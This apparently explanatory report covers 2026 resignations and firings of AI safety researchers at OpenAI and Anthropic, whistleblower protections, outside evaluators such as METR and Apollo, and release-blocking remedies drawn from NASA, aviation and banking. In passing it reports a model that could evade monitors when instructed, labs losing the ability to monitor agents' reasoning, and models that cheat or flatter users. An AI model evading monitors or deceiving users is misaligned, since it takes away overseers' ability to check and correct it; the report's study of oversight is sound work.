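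Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, and that current models were not an extinction threat (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies this support from people still at the company as the main difference from earlier resignations.

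David Robinson had quit OpenAI by early October. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to releasing a system, finding its faults and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this accepts periodic failures, which become more serious as models improve. He wanted labs to use safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

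OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring and holding back models when it needed to slow down (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). It had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but that only partly answers Robinson's point, because staff found the faults after training the model.

### What have the resignations changed?

Kokotajlo's departure had the clearest effect. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, accepting that he could lose his. Vox reported the terms in May 2024, and within about a week OpenAI had told former employees that it would not take their vested equity. It also released them from the promise, unless the promise was mutual. Altman said he was embarrassed and had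 not known about the threat to vested equity. Employees who left later could criticise OpenAI without risking their shares in this way.

The effects of the 2026 resignations are harder to separate from those of the Hugging Face break-in. Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, after the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Robinson's resignation has no such visible result. The main measures in OpenAI's reply to him were ones it had already announced.

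Coxon did encourage others to speak. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that several current and former employees of AI companies voiced similar concerns after he did. He also testified before New York's city council in October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who was promoting a package of AI bills. His testimony publicized the bills, but there is no evidence that it changed their contents.

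### Would it help if they all left?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety-minded staff should leave. He thinks safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admits insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. But he once played down the dangers himself so he could keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others are doing the same.

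His argument is strongest if many people leave together. A lab that lost most of its safety staff would struggle to run the tests its framework requires, and would have to slow down, automate the tests or rewrite the framework. Politicians would also want to know why they had left. Too few people have left so far to test this. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same week Sutskever and Leike resigned.

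Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has few safety staff, though he says it depends on the person's skills. One departure can matter more on a small team. If each safety researcher has an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault, going from ten researchers to nine raises the chance that they all miss it from 35% to 39%. With 50 researchers, that chance is about 0.5%, and losing one hardly changes it. This may be why he makes an exception for Anthropic, which he thinks has many people who would try to put reasonable safety measures in place.

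Noticing a fault helps only if managers act on it. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that tests had to move fast to ship models on time, according to a letter from 20 members of Congress that cites the New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If managers act on only one warning in ten, losing the tenth researcher raises the chance of an uncorrected fault by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about four if they act on every warning.

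Where departing staff go also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over how it was run, and created a lab that takes safety more seriously but also competes in the race. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety, and resigned four months later. Bengio wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, so he is also recruiting for his own project.

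Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public will not support limits on AI progress while it can't see what is happening inside the labs. At METR, he can use his knowledge of safety research to examine several companies. But METR still needs the labs' permission to see most of what he could see as an employee, so leaving for an evaluator is most useful if some former colleagues stay and answer METR's questions.

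### Does a safety team give false reassurance?

Some critics think safety teams make a lab look safer than it is. A safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and argue against stricter laws. Nate Soares has argued that alignment research gives companies an excuse to continue dangerous work.

A safety team that makes each launch safer could still increase total risk if its presence leads the lab to launch more models. Suppose each launch carries a 1% risk of disaster without the team and 0.8% with it. If the team reassures regulators enough that the lab launches five models instead of four, the total risk is about 3.9%, the same as for four launches without the team. With six launches, it rises to about 4.7%.

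Hirschman described a similar problem among officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as dissenters, which eased everyone's conscience and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A safety researcher who objects to every launch could end up in the same position.

But a mass resignation might not remove the reassurance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has pointed out that much ordinary training is already meant to stop models from cheating or flattering users. Most people who do this work are not especially worried about AGI and would stay, and a company could easily present their work to politicians as alignment research.

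Robinson's career supports both sides. The reports he oversaw may have reassured people who noticed only that OpenAI published them, but they also gave readers facts to use against the company, such as the finding that Astra could evade monitors when instructed to. Similarly, the ignored warning about monitoring, which only an insider could have given, did not prevent the break-in but gave lawmakers evidence that executives had known about the problem.

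### Speaking without leaving

Soares would like alignment researchers who stay at their labs to say publicly that the race is crazy and that they wish everyone, including their own employer, would stop. They could mention it briefly in an interview about their research. He thinks that even a dozen respected people at one lab saying this could make it easier for others to express the view. If a company punished them for it, they could leave and give the punishment as the reason.

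Nanda preferred internal channels. He expected a company to stop letting staff who embarrassed it give interviews, and senior managers to come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. The researchers could then lose influence over more important decisions. He also doubted that more than 50 lab employees would call for everyone to stop.

The letter of July 2026 shows that far more people are now willing to speak out, although they asked for a slowdown rather than a halt. Signing with a thousand others is safer than speaking alone, because a company can't easily dismiss them all. Coxon recommended this sort of pressure as he left, urging researchers to "call for different conditions" (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

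Public criticism can also change a policy. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the US government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court that the danger was imminent. After an outcry online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, still objects that the changes would not let states halt training, and urges Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure. He argues that this works because companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit people.

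### What still keeps people quiet

A lab can still influence an employee who never signed a non-disparagement clause. Unvested shares give her a reason to stay and avoid trouble. At Anthropic, Coxon would have had to stay two more months for his first shares to vest. Confidentiality rules may stop her from describing the evidence behind her concern, so outsiders hear only that she is worried. If she leaves, she also loses access to the models, and her knowledge soon goes out of date.

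Staff may be afraid to speak out even without a specific threat. One researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to speak publicly even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. He later suggested choosing actions that the company would clearly look unjust for firing someone over.

That is difficult when the two sides disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing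 of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three fired researchers wrote that she had clicked on it by accident and told an executive.

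OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, but did not say what the breach was (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to fire people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules may avoid all such conversations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers told OpenAI's oversight bodies their former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

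They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors. The dismissals still weaken the case for staying, because an employee who decides to stay can be dismissed anyway.

### What protection does a whistleblower have?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A company may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe either that:

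- its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk; or
- it has violated the law's rules on transparency, for example by making false statements about such risks.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do so in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

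The law protects reports to California's Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This protection is strong because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

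Other laws cover some of the people and subjects that SB 53 leaves out.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | Contractors and most engineers |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A suspected violation of any law | Dangers that are legal |
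| US securities law | People who report to the securities regulator, and employees of listed companies who report internally | Fraud on investors and other securities violations | Dangers the company has disclosed honestly |
| EU whistleblower rules, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Violations of the AI Act | Hard to use for someone employed in California |

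In November, Anthropic's employees gained the whistleblower protection that covers staff of listed companies. But the company's listing documents warn that AI could be catastrophic, so to be protected, an employee would probably need evidence that it had misled investors about something more specific.

The American laws in the table generally don't protect an employee who takes her concerns to a newspaper or posts them on X. The EU rules sometimes do, for example when the public is in imminent danger. Robinson was probably a covered employee under SB 53, but an essay in The Atlantic is not a protected report. Coxon's job was to train models, so he probably wasn't covered.

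SB 53 could protect Korbak if a court found that OpenAI fired him for warning his superiors about a catastrophic danger. It probably would not help if the court found that OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, because the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, even when the company has asked its staff to talk to one. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer told New York's city council that the company had strong policies against retaliation, but said she had not been involved in the dismissals (Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

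One of Menin's bills would go further and give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The reward would depend on the size of the fine. For example, a 30% share of California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be $300,000, far less than an engineer with $5 million in unvested shares would lose by being fired.

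## What would make a safety objection harder to overrule?

Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who objects to a launch, but her managers can still launch. Her objection would be harder to overrule if someone outside the product teams could block the launch, or if her managers had to answer to auditors, outside assessors or the law. Spaceflight, aviation and banking have tried most of these remedies, with mixed results.

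### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch. NASA's safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for their funding.

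The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority that alone could waive the shuttle's technical requirements. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before Challenger, the manager of the booster project had waived his own launch constraint six times in a row. Under the board's plan, he would have needed the authority's approval each time.

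NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists in particular systems. It soon adopted a simpler arrangement, in which engineers and safety staff at each NASA centre hold the authority and are paid from outside the projects they check. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal, level by level, to the head of the agency.

The first serious test came in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not press the matter because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

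The new authority therefore did not stop the launch, but Griffin knew about the objections and had to overrule them in his own name. The officials who approved Challenger's last flight never heard the engineers' objections. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but that is too few to prove that the technical authority worked, especially as NASA had also modified the tank and begun inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit.

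The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, one of the board's models, has a longer record. The Navy set it up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Under it, a programme manager can choose only among options that an independent technical authority has already accepted. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and has lost one since, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better designs and training probably contributed, but SUBSAFE has the best record of any remedy considered here.

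An AI lab that copied SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, would put a technical officer in charge of the danger thresholds and the tests, with a budget from the board. An executive who wanted an exception would have to ask that officer for one. This would fail if the chief executive could replace the officer or cut the budget. SUBSAFE also covers a narrow problem, keeping water out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface, and inspectors can check the welds. No lab has an equivalent way to inspect a model's aims.

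### Reviewers on the company's payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf. The agency avoids hiring thousands of specialists, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Delegation was already common between February 2009 and April 2018, a period in which no passenger died in an accident on a US airline.

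Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both, new flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Kroll, Smart and colleagues write in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to this software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

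The employees who certified the design on the FAA's behalf still depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. A 2020 congressional report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who could do this work and prohibited managers from interfering with it.

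Better evidence that payment matters comes from Gujarat in India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected some factories to be assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and checked a sample of the readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

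Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though it discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies give it free access and tokens. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the lab's permission to do its next assessment.

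### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that labs do the same:

- The researchers and product managers who build a model own its risks and have to control them.
- Risk, legal and safety specialists advise those teams and challenge their judgement.
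- Internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to management.

A lab's safety team usually belongs to the second group, but it often designs the safeguards it judges. Schuett argues that spelling out who does what would expose risks that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. In another paper, on internal audit, he adds that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to contact. An auditor might find, for instance, that a lab's monitors covered only a tenth of its employees' use of a model, without having to judge whether the model was misaligned.

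Schuett acknowledges that auditors add friction, that managers can capture them, and that much depends on the auditors' ability. There is little direct evidence that the arrangement works. British banks had adopted it before the financial crisis, and a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that responsibilities were blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who made money. That agrees with the evidence from American banks, where the quality of the board's oversight mattered more than having a chief risk officer.

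Extra layers of review, like extra tests, add little protection if they share a weakness. If all three groups rely on the same test results, and the tests miss 20% of faults, at least 20% will get through no matter how many people sign off. Kroll and colleagues warn that staff can come to treat risk management activities as ends in themselves. An auditor who only confirms that a review took place would have found nothing wrong with the week of testing for GPT-4o. She would be more useful if she repeated a sample of the tests herself.

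### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers once had almost no standing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR's staff had signed confidentiality agreements, had too little access for a proper evaluation, and had no formal assurance that their findings would inform a release.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company and its evaluators understand about its systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague.

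OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. The table compares two of them with Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected evaluations |
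| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about internal-only models |
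| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can report whether this affected its conclusions |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

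These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

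The restrictions on conversations may matter most to safety staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's assessors, they have to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal messages. A worried engineer therefore can't privately tell Apollo where to look, and she knows that Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

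Neither company's programme has a secure legal basis. The labs choose their assessors and can decline to renew an agreement. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and Transluce's published terms don't mention who could end the work early. The labs also have more bargaining power than the assessors. As late as October 5, both labs were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and it had softened its position by October 8. It still requires newer evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, to get its approval before they publish (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

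A dispute broke out within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks continued. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo could at least complain in public, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

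### What METR could and could not publish

An earlier METR project shows what an outsider can achieve with good access. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

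An employee at Anthropic who thought the same could now cite a respected outside opinion, but few people can check it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger METR was measuring.

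Assessors who have access may also lack the time or staff to use it well. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

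Transluce has narrow access, but it will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, and it can also take disputes about access to the committee. The committee can halt a release, so an assessor's warning could reach people with the power to act on it even if OpenAI kept it from the public. The committee's part-time members would then have to judge the warning themselves.

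### Can the law stop a release?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks or submit to checks, but none requires them to get approval before a launch. The European Union can take a model off the market.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines, but no approval before release |
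| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines, but no approval before release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028 | No approval before release |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

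New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that rule. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That would have little effect on a lab that stood to lose $17 billion by waiting, as in the earlier example.

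These laws help an objector less directly. Under SB 53, a lab that makes an important change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Managers can still relax a rule that blocks a launch, but they can't keep the change secret. The law also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, since internal use involves no launch that would bring those risks to light. The law's weakness is that the lab writes the framework it has to follow and can keep it vague.

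Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier AI labs. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. An auditor who finds that a lab ignored its own procedure gives the safety staff evidence that does not depend on their reputation. But the audits will mostly cover models that customers are already using, and the first are more than a year away.

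The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has its own version of the three lines of defence, which separates responsibility for owning risks, monitoring them, overseeing the work and providing assurance to the board. Signatories also promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

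The code lets the developer set the acceptable level of risk. It also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. Developers must send the Commission their report on a model by the time they release it, so officials will usually have to decide whether to withdraw a model rather than whether to allow its release. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. That would be $1.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion in revenue, enough to influence a decision about a short delay.

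### Which remedies still depend on trust?

A technical authority with the sole power to grant exceptions comes closest to replacing social capital. Scolese and O'Connor did not need Griffin to like them, because the rules required him to hear their recommendations. A regulator's power to withdraw a model depends even less on anyone's standing inside the company. Internal auditors and embedded assessors rely on social capital much more, because they need employees to tell them where to look and a board or chief executive who acts on what they find. At OpenAI, even employees' freedom to speak to Apollo depends on the company's approval.

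None of these remedies settles a technical dispute. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists outside the labs could then judge it for themselves and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. This will be hard when the best evidence is also commercially valuable, as Anthropic's redactions show.

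A rule can settle a release decision even while the experts disagree. Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The engineers who trained the model put the chance at 0.5%, and the safety team puts it at 10%. If the managers weigh the two estimates by how likely each team is to be right, they can release the model only if they are about 95% sure that the safety team is wrong. They can tell that they are far less confident than that without understanding the model's internal activity. Without a stated limit, they could side with the engineers.

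A rule could also settle what to do with an inconclusive assessment. Researchers at the safety nonprofit Nightingale predict that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result for OpenAI's models. If the rule put the burden of proof on the lab, that report would be a reason to wait, and OpenAI would have a reason to give Apollo better access.
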